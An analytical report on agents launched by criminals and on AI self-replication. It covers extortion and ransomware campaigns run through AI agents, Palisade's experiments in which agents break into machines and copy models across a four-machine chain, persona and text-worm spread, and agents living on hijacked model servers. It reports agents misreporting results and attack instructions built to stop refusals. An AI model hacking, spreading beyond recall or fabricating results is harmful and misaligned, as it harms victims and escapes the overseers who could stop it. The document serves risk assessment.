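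Developers can also respond in ways that outsiders cannot, because they control the sandbox, can read the record of what an agent did, and can stop the model itself. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the Hugging Face hack was a case of negligence. A company can correct its negligence, which would lower E, but nobody can correct the behaviour of every launcher.

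Providers can cut off access to hosted models, so people launching rogue agents have reason to use open-weight ones, which are weaker. In Air and colleagues' tests, the best open-weight model copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse, while the best hosted model installed a copy of another model in 81%. Among the hosted models, Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. The gap in ability may not last, because an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip already matched GPT-5.4 on the task.

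If that gap closes, L should rise. Air and colleagues note that better small models would also help an escaping system, which could switch to one instead of carrying its own weights away. All three rates might then rise together. Doubling every rate in the starting example leaves the chance that a launched case comes first at 83%, but cuts the average wait for a first case from about eight months to about four.

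## What have criminals' autonomous agents done so far?

Between mid-2025 and November 2026, criminals and state-backed spies used agents to break into several hundred organisations, steal data, demand ransoms and, in one case, wipe a victim's databases. In all the main cases, operators could still recall their agents, so these agents were rogue only in the inclusive sense that their victims could not control them. The cases are relevant to the claim about launched agents because they provide the first real figures on how often such agents succeed, what they cost and how much work they leave to their operators.

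### Two campaigns from 2025

The first well-documented case appeared in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A criminal whom the company tracks as GTG-2002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic said the attacks had potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

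The operator gave the agent, Claude Code, a standing file of instructions with preferred methods, advice on choosing targets and a false account of the work's purpose. The agent then scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped break into networks, collected passwords and copied records. It also went through the victims' finances to work out how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of two or three days.

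Anthropic said the agent made both tactical and strategic decisions, but it described the agent's part in the live break-ins as "direct operational support". Three months later it wrote that people had been "very much still in the loop" and that the operator had started with remote connections that were already compromised. On the control scale, the agent was therefore directed. Anthropic did not say how many organisations the operator tried to break into or whether anyone paid, so the success rate and profit cannot be calculated.

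The second campaign was espionage rather than crime, and Anthropic attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002. A person entered a target, and a harness built around Claude Code divided the work among several instances of the model. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins. If that means three to five, the success rate was about 10% to 17%.

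Claude scouted networks, found and tested weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

The company inferred this share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't publish the calculation. Its two worked examples roughly agree with the estimate. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. The person's share is at most about 14% in both, based on the longest human time and the shortest machine time. But the share of working time doesn't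 show who was in charge. If nobody had approved the attack in the first example, Claude's preparation would have ended in a written summary and no break-in.

Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* suggests that these false reports may explain the low success rate. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic released a detailed narrative without the technical data needed to confirm it, as The Express Tribune pointed out.

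### JadePuffer, the agent that lost the key

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment for the key. In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware operation that an AI agent had run from end to end. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) gave the operator that name and reconstructed the attack from commands the agent had sent.

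The attack began on a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, which had a known flaw. The agent searched that server for passwords and access keys, then moved to its real target, a separate database server belonging to a victim Sysdig has not named. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address. It then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the data had already been copied to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this.

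The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never stored or sent it, which left its operator with no key to sell. Clark concluded that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address may also have been a mistake. It is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data, but it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins. Clark could not tell whether the model had invented the address or the operator had supplied it.

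He calls the operation autonomous mainly because of how the agent handled failure. When an administrator account it had created did not work, the agent found the cause and sent a correct fix 31 seconds later, faster than a person could have read the error and written the code. It did similar things elsewhere in a run of more than 600 separate commands. The commands were full of plain-language explanations of their purpose, which people rarely write into code they will use once. The agent also responded sensibly to text from the server that an ordinary scanning program would have ignored.

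This is good evidence that a model wrote the commands, but weaker evidence that nobody was supervising. A person could have watched the whole run or given new instructions between stages, and Clark acknowledged that he could not see the agent's instructions or settings. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) nevertheless reported that there was "no human at the keyboard". Clark himself said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the operation. The agent also had full administrator credentials for the database. It had not found these credentials in the victim's systems, so somebody had probably stolen them earlier. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) says that the operator exploited the first flaw and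 the model did the rest.

The whole account comes from Sysdig. Brandefense (2026), another security company, notes that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed it. Clark mentions planted text and a "jail" on the Langflow server, so the server was apparently a decoy for studying attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, the operator had returned to the same server by 20 July with a new program aimed at about 180 file types, mostly related to machine learning. The new program was a clear technical advance on the first attack.

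### An agent that failed while its operator succeeded

Later that July, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator who ran the Hermes agent on a DeepSeek model and sent it orders through Telegram. The researchers could read the agent's session log because the agent had accidentally put its operator's files online. They recovered an opening task, dated 7 May 2026, and no further instructions, so the rest of the session is an unusually clear record of what an agent chose to do on its own.

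The agent began with Langflow, the product that JadePuffer exploited, but targeted a different flaw. It downloaded published attack code, listed 84 Langflow servers and found one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because the server wasn't configured in the way the attack required. The agent judged Langflow a poor target, so it compared ten families of software by how widely people used them, looked up recent public attack code and settled on n8n, a program for automating office work. It counted more than 25,000 n8n servers in China.

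The agent sampled about 100 of those servers, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The attack needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, but every form the agent found required a login. It then scanned more than 50 other servers, and none had an open form. The log ends there, with no break-ins.

Meanwhile the operator, working by hand with conventional tools, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers hosting data-analysis notebooks. One of his targets was a Malaysian government body, which he attacked over several days. These 14 successes make up about 3% of the more than 460 targets Unit 42 counted across the automated and manual work. However, the operator had also set up OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in the folders where he developed his attacks. The chat logs are missing, so it is unclear whether an AI helped to write the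 code that worked.

Unit 42 called the agent's margin of failure "narrow", since servers with weaker settings would have been open to attack. But almost any failed attack would succeed against weak enough security, and requiring a login is about the most basic protection a server can have. The researchers also credited the agent with doing hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes, which seems generous for a process that ended with version checks on about 40 machines. The agent did notice that an approach was failing and switch to a more promising one without being told, whereas Auto-GPT mostly got stuck in loops at that point.

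### A hundred break-ins for about $5,000

Agents did far better that autumn. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the web for unprotected control panels of Cairn, a free program that sets agents to work on open-ended problems. He found about two dozen that people were using for malicious purposes and watched the agents at work. According to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, published on 19 October 2026, the busiest operator wrote in Chinese and began on 25 September, targeting online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

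The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined the preferred ways to break in. The agents did nearly everything else. They tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into more than 100, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Reuters reported that they seemed to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main application, so they searched for other systems connected to it. They found a control panel open to the internet, discovered a subtle flaw in how it processed data and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience, said such solutions were "not straightforward" to find.

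NorForge's own counts differ slightly. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*, a news article on its findings, gives 1,269 attack projects across three groups of activity, 1,139 of them from the Chinese-language group. The larger figure in the press may therefore combine more than one operator. The success rate is similar either way, since a hundred break-ins is 8.3% of 1,200 attempts and 8.8% of 1,139. NorForge's own average is about 10%.

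Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers charge for their models. That is a little over $4 for each site tried, or about $50 for each successful break-in, including the cost of the failures. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out that nobody has seen the bill. The estimate also leaves out the operator's time and any other equipment. If each attempt lasted 23 hours, the agents ran for about 27,600 hours at roughly 18 cents an hour. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 14 years to match that, though an agent's hour and a skilled tester's hour are not worth the same.

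The $50 bought initial access to a website, and that access could be worth very little. TechRadar reports that the operator wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents had reached a separate site that held only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that the agents had seen anything sensitive. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site that a supplier ran for it. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took from any of the victims.

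This is still the best-supported of the cases. Reuters identified the victims itself by reading the Cairn records, and several confirmed a break-in. Their confirmation matters because Claude had invented results in the espionage campaign, and an operator's control panel could easily list successes that never happened. Most of the hundred or so companies did not reply to Reuters, so the total is less certain.

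### ARTEX and a crowd of operators

By then many operators were using the same harness, ARTEX. An anonymous developer released it in July 2026 as a free tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, an operator supplies a target and an objective, and the program splits the objective into tasks for specialised agents. A dashboard lets the operator follow their progress and intervene. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek.

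The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that criminals and other attackers had been using the tool since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to administrator-level control in under three hours. *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công*, from the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, attributes this figure to Microsoft data that the FBI passed on. The figure describes the fastest cases, so it is not directly comparable to Cairn's average of 23 hours.

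The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run several complex attacks at once. The agents are particularly good at finding systems that companies neglect, such as supplier portals and old services that nobody has switched off. They also generate a lot of conspicuous traffic, which defenders can notice and act on if they have time.

The known victims include three of South Korea's largest banks, Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The article reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

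Accounts of the largest attack are less consistent. Attackers compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and used it to reach customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Infosecurity Magazine writes that this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes attempted sign-ins, and IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says the figure does not mean 2,250 confirmed breaches. Huntress, a security company, identified at least 162 compromised customers, about 7% of those the attackers tried.

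Reports on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that also used ARTEX, disagree more widely. iAfrica cites the security company CrowdStrike as saying that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine, a success rate of about 4.5%. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says CrowdStrike found that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Out of the same 200 organisations, that would be a success rate of about 70%, which is far out of line with every other campaign. The two articles may count breaches differently or cover different periods, or one of them may be mistaken.

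### Success rates and costs

| Campaign | Who counted | Tried | Broken into | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, GTG-2002 | Anthropic | Not published | At least 17, potentially | Unknown |
| Espionage, GTG-1002 | Anthropic | About 30 | A handful | 10–17% |
| Hermes agent alone | Unit 42 | 4 servers attacked, 50 or more others scanned | 0 | 0% |
| Hermes operator, all methods | Unit 42 | More than 460 | 14, all by hand | About 3% |
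| Cairn operator | NorForge | 1,139 to 1,200 or more | More than 100 | 8–10% |
| ARTEX, ConnectWise customers | Huntress | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7% |
| ARTEX, Vapor Panda | CrowdStrike, by the lower account | More than 200 | At least 9 | About 4.5% |

The rates are not really comparable. GTG-1002's operators hand-picked major organisations, which are harder to break into than a small online shop, and the ConnectWise attackers already had a way into the customers' accounts through a supplier. "Tried" can also mean anything from a day of sustained effort to a single failed sign-in.

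What counts as an attempt matters most for the Hermes agent, which had no successful break-ins. If only the four servers it seriously attacked count, an agent with the Cairn operator's success rate of 8.3% would still fail at all four 71% of the time, so we can infer almost nothing about the Hermes agent's ability. If the 50 others count as well, such an agent would have less than a 1% chance of failing every time, and the Hermes agent looks clearly worse. But the Cairn agents spent most of a day on a typical successful break-in, while the Hermes agent spent a few moments on most of its servers, and that alone could explain the difference.

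The Cairn figure of $50 is the only published cost per break-in. At that price, even a low success rate is probably enough for a criminal. An operator who fails nine times in ten loses a few dollars on each failure and can keep the agents running overnight, whereas a person attacking by hand would have to decide which targets were worth the effort. Low costs should lead to more launches, which would raise the chance that an agent eventually escapes its operator's control.

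That chance remains almost unmeasured. Suppose that each of NorForge's 1,269 projects counts as a launch and that none of the agents got beyond recall, since nobody has reported one that did. A standard rule of thumb for zero events, three divided by the number of trials, then gives an upper limit of about one in 420 at 95% confidence. The earlier model of competing routes used an illustrative rate of one in a million, and ruling out a rate that low would take about three million launches without an escape. The Cairn agents also had no instruction to escape.

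### What the researchers could see

Each of these accounts comes from a source that saw only part of the activity. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how its own model was used, so it would have missed any work that GTG-1002 did with other software. Sysdig saw the commands that arrived at a server but not the operator's instructions. Amazon, which runs decoy systems to attract attackers, recorded ARTEX agents searching for keys to other people's AI accounts to fund further searches. According to IBTimes UK, Amazon could not verify what those agents claimed to have achieved on anyone else's machines.

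Unit 42, NorForge and the security company Check Point all read records that operators had left open to the internet. Check Point examined the databases of ten badly configured ARTEX installations, about 0.4% of the 2,557 systems it found that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard. Nobody knows how many of the rest belong to criminals. These samples overrepresent careless operators, because someone who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware and protects his control panel would not appear in them. If careful operators are also more skilled, the published cases understate what launched agents can do.

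There is also a bias in the other direction, because security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and an unusual attack gets more attention than a routine one. Often only one company has the evidence. In *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a review of several of the summer's incidents, the security company Tenable notes that the attribution of an agent-run campaign against Taiwan depended on one firm's analysis. Tenable thought a contractor close to the Chinese state, or a patriotic hacker, was slightly more likely to be responsible than the state itself.

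The companies called agents "autonomous" on different evidence. Anthropic relied on the share of the work the agents did, Clark on the speed and character of the agent's corrections, and Unit 42 on the absence of further instructions in a log that may be incomplete. Fagerland had the most direct evidence of the four, because he could see the operator's very short instructions and the agents working for hours afterwards. By his account the Cairn agents were largely unattended, and the Hermes agent was too throughout its recorded session. However much of the work GTG-1002's agents did, they waited for approval at each important step, so their operators were directing them.

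### Is their capability still modest?

As expected, early launched agents did nothing beyond the reach of skilled people in 2025. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary security tools that anyone could download, and its operators lost time to the agent's fabrications. The extortionist's agent worked faster than a person could, but on tasks that criminal gangs already did. In mid-2026, Clark wrote that none of JadePuffer's individual techniques was new or sophisticated.

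No published case shows an agent breaking into something that a good human team could not have broken into. The Cairn break-ins come closer to being an exception, because Fagerland was impressed by particular solutions and the agents kept searching through dead ends for many hours. Still, an experienced tester could have found the same control panel and the same flaw.

Agents have increased how much one criminal can do. Working through 1,200 websites in a few weeks would otherwise take a sizeable team, which few criminals could have paid for. In late 2026 the agents are still only modestly capable at any single break-in, but some time that year the amount one operator could do with them became substantial.

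The suggestion by Clark and the FBI that agents have made skill unnecessary is less clearly true. The most successful ARTEX users identified so far are an organised gang and state-linked espionage groups. JadePuffer's operator had administrator credentials from another source and still ended up with a ransom demand that nobody had any reason to pay. The Hermes operator called himself a security researcher, and his own work succeeded where his agent's failed. The Cairn operator is the best candidate for an unskilled person who achieved a great deal, but nothing published shows how skilled that person was.

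## Can a launched agent keep itself running and copy itself?

The agents in the criminal cases ran for hours or weeks, but each had an operator supplying accounts, machines and instructions. An agent gets beyond recall only if it can keep running without that person. It needs a model to do its planning, a machine to run its harness and a way to pay for both. It doesn't need to copy itself, but if it has only one copy, switching off one machine stops it. Agents have copied themselves from machine to machine in laboratories, and criminals' agents have stolen the model access they needed to keep running. No one has yet shown that a single agent could do both for long without its operator.

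### Copying a model and copying an agent's files

An agent can copy the model that does its planning, or it can copy only the text files that distinguish it from other agents using the same model. A copy of the model needs no outside company to do its planning, but the model's files are huge and run only on machines with powerful graphics chips. The text files fit on the cheapest rented server, but the copy must still call a model running elsewhere, and whoever runs that model can cut it off.

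*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 forum post by eggsyntax, concerns agents' text files. Its main example is OpenClaw, whose agents keep their character, working rules and memories in such files. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the harness adds the working rules to the model's instructions at every turn, and those rules direct the model to read the other files before doing anything else. The harness also wakes the agent about every thirty minutes, so it can act even when nobody has messaged it. OpenClaw is free to download, so a server with the program, the agent's files and access to a model has everything that made up the original agent.

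Eggsyntax considers the technical steps well within the ability of current models, which seems right, since setting up a server is routine work for a coding agent. Getting money is harder. Some hosting companies offer free machines, and an owner may have left the agent with a working payment method, but the agent would eventually have to earn money. People have tried having their agents bet on prediction markets, do gig work, launch cryptocurrency tokens and apply for jobs. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many of these attempts fail and some succeed, but adds that hype is hard to separate from fact, partly because some people profit from selling guides to making money with OpenClaw.

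The post describes a threat but reports no experiment. Eggsyntax expects agents that spread this way to appear sooner than models that steal their own weights and to do less harm, roughly as computer viruses do. The post also proposes tests, such as whether an agent can keep itself running on an outside host for a week. The UK's AI Security Institute had already measured some of the component skills in 2025 with a set of tests called RepliBench. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. But the institute scored the tasks separately, so the results don't show whether a model could do them all in sequence.

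*persona self replication experiment*, from April 2026, examined the transfer of a persona, a consistent character that a model can take on, from one model to another. It did not test eggsyntax's idea, though it sounds similar. The researchers used an "awakened" persona from Reddit, a text that encourages a model to regard itself as a being with a continuing identity. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on example conversations until it favoured this persona, then had the persona plan its own transfer to an unmodified GPT-4o. The persona specified the topics and behaviours to preserve, Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped turn these into 50 training conversations, and the researchers trained the unmodified model on them.

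Afterwards the fresh model preferred the persona even without instructions. On a scale from −2 to +2, it rated the persona 1.38 points above the average of six other identities, whereas the unmodified model had rated it 1.08 points below. The researchers also showed the original persona pairs of answers, one from itself and one from the copy, both given the persona's text as instructions. It picked its own answer 29 times out of 50, which is not reliably better than guessing, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%. Transferring the persona to a different model, Llama 3.3, changed that model's preferences much less.

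In one comparison test, the researchers gave the persona's text to an unmodified GPT-4o without any training. The original persona picked its own answer only 11 times out of 50 and usually chose the plain model's instead. The researchers think it could tell the two apart but judged the plain model's version more genuine. Whether or not they are right, the text alone produced a convincing copy on the model the persona came from, which supports eggsyntax's view that copying a few files may be enough. The experiment doesn't show whether a persona could spread unaided, because the researchers supplied the accounts, the helper and the training.

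### How Palisade tested whole-model copying

In the May 2026 experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an agent had to break into another machine and leave a working copy of a model there. Most runs used two containers (sealed-off environments that behave like separate computers) on one server with graphics chips. One container held the agent and the files to copy. The other ran a small web application that the researchers had built with one security flaw. In a single instruction at the start, the researchers named the target and told the agent to break in, obtain login details and install the whole system, and nobody approved its steps after that.

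With open-weight models, the first agent broke in and then started a second one to do the copying, so that the long record of the break-in wouldn't fill the model's context window. Agents using hosted models did everything in one session and installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead of their own.

The researchers tracked progress through eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. The table shows how many runs reached each one against the first target, excluding runs where the model refused.

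| Milestone | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Found the web application | 48 | 36 | 35 |
| Obtained login details | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Logged in to the target | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Gained administrator control | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Found the model files to copy | 27 | 35 | 35 |
| Copied them to the target | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| Started the model there | 16 | 4 | 34 |
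| Got an answer from the copy | 16 (33%) | 2 (6%) | 29 (81%) |

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained control of the target in every run but left a working copy in only two (6%). Claude Opus 4.5 also gained control every time and left a working copy in 16% of runs. A successor released nine months after Opus 4 raised the rate to 81%. It was no better at this easy break-in but far better at moving and starting a large model. So most of the rise came from better systems administration, an ordinary skill that developers are unlikely to hold back because companies pay for it.

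OpenAI's models improved later and by less. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 132 runs, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. Among the open-weight models, the small Qwen3.6-27B did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%). Qwen3.5-35B never succeeded, but a newer model of the same size succeeded in 13% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B failed to get login details in 20 of its 48 runs, and in 11 more it moved the files but couldn't get the model running. Air and colleagues attribute most failures late in the task to agents filling their context windows or to file transfers that took too long.

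The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how well a strong agent installs a weaker one. The copy runs on Qwen and would attack its next target with Qwen's ability, so that figure is weak evidence of how far such a system would spread after the first step.

### Refusals and the three-step chain

Leaving out refusals is reasonable when estimating what a determined operator could achieve, because the operator can reword the request or train the model not to refuse. It is less reasonable for copies running on their own, because nobody is there to do this. Refusals also varied between targets in ways that would be hard to predict. Qwen3.5-122B refused in most runs at the first target, in none of 114 at the second, and in 327 of 421 at the third. Counting refusals as failures lowers Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 33% to 27%, and Qwen3.5-122B's success rate at the third target from 6% to about 1%.

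The researchers used the second and third targets to test whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of a machine that an agent had taken over and started a new run from that state against another target with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded in 9% of runs at the second target and 6% at the third.

They then tried a chain without containers or saved states, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine, installed itself and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different security flaw, and no person intervened after the start. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the test,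 with the last copy working and able to continue.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a launched agent could spread without its operator, but it doesn't show how often one would. At the same model's 33% success rate in the containers, three successes in a row would happen about one time in 27.

The targets were also easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall for web traffic or software that watches for intruders. Each stored login details for the whole machine where someone who broke into the web application could read them, which real sites rarely do. The researchers provided machines with suitable graphics chips and enough disk space, and gave the agent the name of its target. In the four-machine chain, they arranged for that name to lead to the next machine each time, so no copy had to search for a target. Air and colleagues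 think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would probably be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, but they did not test this.

### How many targets each copy must try

Whether copies multiply depends on how many targets each one tries and how often it succeeds. Suppose a copy tries k suitable targets before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. On average it leaves behind R = k × p new copies. If R stays the same, one agent leads to an average of Rⁿ copies in the nth generation. This number grows only if R is greater than 1, so k must be greater than 1/p. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections.

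| Success rate per target | Where it comes from | Targets each copy must try |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B, refusals left out (16 of 48) | More than 3 |
| 27% | The same runs, refusals counted (16 of 59) | More than 3.7 |
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B, self-driven chain (2 of 32) | More than 16 |
| 1.4% | Qwen3.5-122B, third target, refusals counted (6 of 421) | More than 70 |

In most container runs, the researchers' software started each new agent. In the self-driven variant, which is the most relevant to an agent that its operator can no longer call back, the agent that installed the copy also had to launch it against the next target. This worked in 2 of 32 runs with the larger Qwen model and 1 of 16 with a smaller one. Air and colleagues describe these rates as close to the ordinary ones, but the larger model's 6% is a third of its usual 19%. The samples are too small to show whether the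 difference is real. With 2 successes in 32, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 20%, so an agent might need from 5 to nearly 60 targets, on average, for each successful copy.

Below the threshold, an outbreak stays small. If each copy tries ten targets with a 6% chance of success on each, R is 0.6, and the total number of copies, including the original, averages 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Above the threshold, growth is likely but not certain, because the first few copies may all fail. If each copy tries five targets with a one in three chance on each, R is about 1.7, yet the line still dies out about 22% of the time. If that happens, a human launcher can start another agent, so his help still matters after the launch.

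In laboratory conditions, a copy could replace itself without much difficulty. If it survived for a day and spent an hour on each target, it could try 24 targets, which is enough even at a 6% success rate. Real targets take longer and are harder to break into. The Cairn agents succeeded at about 8.3% of the sites they tried, and a successful break-in typically took 23 hours. Qwen3.6-27B left a working copy in 16 of the 28 runs (57%) in which it gained control of the machine. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 4.7%, so each copy would have to try more than 21 suitable targets, on average, to replace itself. If it spent 23 hours on each and worked on one at a time, that would take about three weeks without interruption.

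Even that estimate is probably generous. The Cairn agents used stronger models than Qwen3.6-27B, and access to a website usually doesn't give control of the machine. Each target also needs the right chips. If, for illustration, only one server in a hundred had them, a copy that couldn't identify those servers in advance would have to try more than 2,100. Smaller models would ease this constraint because they can run on more machines.

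An agent that spreads as text doesn't need chips at the target. In *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), text spread from one OpenClaw agent to another on a private test network, with 64.5% success over 1,800 trials and chains of up to five steps. At that rate, the spread would continue if each copy reached two new agents, though the text drifted from the original as agents passed it on. The owners of the affected agents would already be paying for the models the copies used.

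### Earning a living honestly

An agent that copies only its files must earn enough to cover its costs, and more than that to multiply. Based on the rough estimate of 18 cents an hour for model use in the Cairn campaign, an agent running all month might need only about $130, plus the cost of a small server. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that agents should compete well at any work they can do, because they can accept much lower pay than a person would. But if many agents can do the same job, competition among them should push the price down towards the cost of running one, leaving little money for making copies.

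The most ambitious claim to have solved this came in February 2026 from the developer of Automaton, who goes by Sigil. He wrote on X that his AI was the first to support itself financially, improve itself and copy itself without human involvement, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. He presented it as the start of "Web 4.0", an internet in which AI systems own money and act for themselves. Criminals usually want to keep control of their agents, but Sigil advertised giving it up, which makes Automaton a rare launch that aimed at something rogue in the strict sense.

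Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied on 19 February, "Bro, this is wrong." He objected to lengthening what he called the feedback distance between humans and AIs, meaning roughly how long an AI acts before human judgement corrects it. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he argued that a longer distance currently produces "slop" rather than solutions to people's problems, and that it raises the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. He added that Ethereum exists to free people, and that creating something else that acts on its own does not serve that purpose if people end up no better off.

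EtherWorld also reports Buterin as saying that many supposedly independent agents depend on a few large companies for their models, and that giving an agent a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't change that. This makes Automaton look less alarming for now, because a company could still withdraw the model. Buterin's longer-term warning would apply once agents could run on capable models that no company controls.

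Automaton's abilities remain claims by its maker. EtherWorld and ForkLog give no figures for what its agents earned, how many copies they made or how long they lasted, and neither reports an outside test. On the day Sigil posted his description, it could also have fit an agent that would run out of its starting money within a week.

### Living on other people's models

Stealing computing power has worked better for agents than earning the money to pay for it. Many people run open-weight models on their own servers without setting a password, so anyone who finds the server can use the model. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that security researchers found 175,000 publicly accessible servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting such models. About half could take automated actions as well as generate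 text. The owner pays for the electricity and hardware, and there is no commercial provider that could close the agent's account.

Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected model server, and in the summer of 2026 it received a complete set of instructions for an attack agent. The operators evidently took the decoy for a real model. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the instructions directed the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone. They included about 74 tools and a passage intended to stop commercial models from refusing. The operators called the unsupervised setting "Skynet" mode, after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

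TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's view that tools for finding more leaked keys and open servers point to "a design meant to sustain itself". If it worked as intended, each hijacked model would help to find the next one, and the agent could lose any one host and keep running. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the decoy received instructions to install miners, steal login details and recruit other AI systems but carried out none of them, so TechRadar overstates what happened when it says that the agent did these things. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, a Russian summary of coverage by The Register, adds that the researchers had no evidence of anyone using the tool in large real attacks. Nobody has published evidence of a self-sustaining agent working.

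The design also falls short of self-replication. Infosecurity Magazine says the hijacked model does the planning, while the tool's own modules scan, break in and install miners on separate victims' machines. The published account does not mention the agent installing a copy of its harness on those machines. The operators therefore probably kept the harness on a machine of their own and could stop the agent by closing it.

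The evidence that attackers run agents on strangers' models is firmer. In June 2026 Sysdig recorded an attacker using an unprotected Ollama server to drive a tool that makes hundreds of model calls per attack. Infobae describes three operators whom the security company Zenity Labs caught taking over exposed model servers between March and May, one of whom directed his tool at a working French auction site. In all of these cases the operator chose to use the stolen model, so none is an example of an agent seeking out a model to keep itself running.

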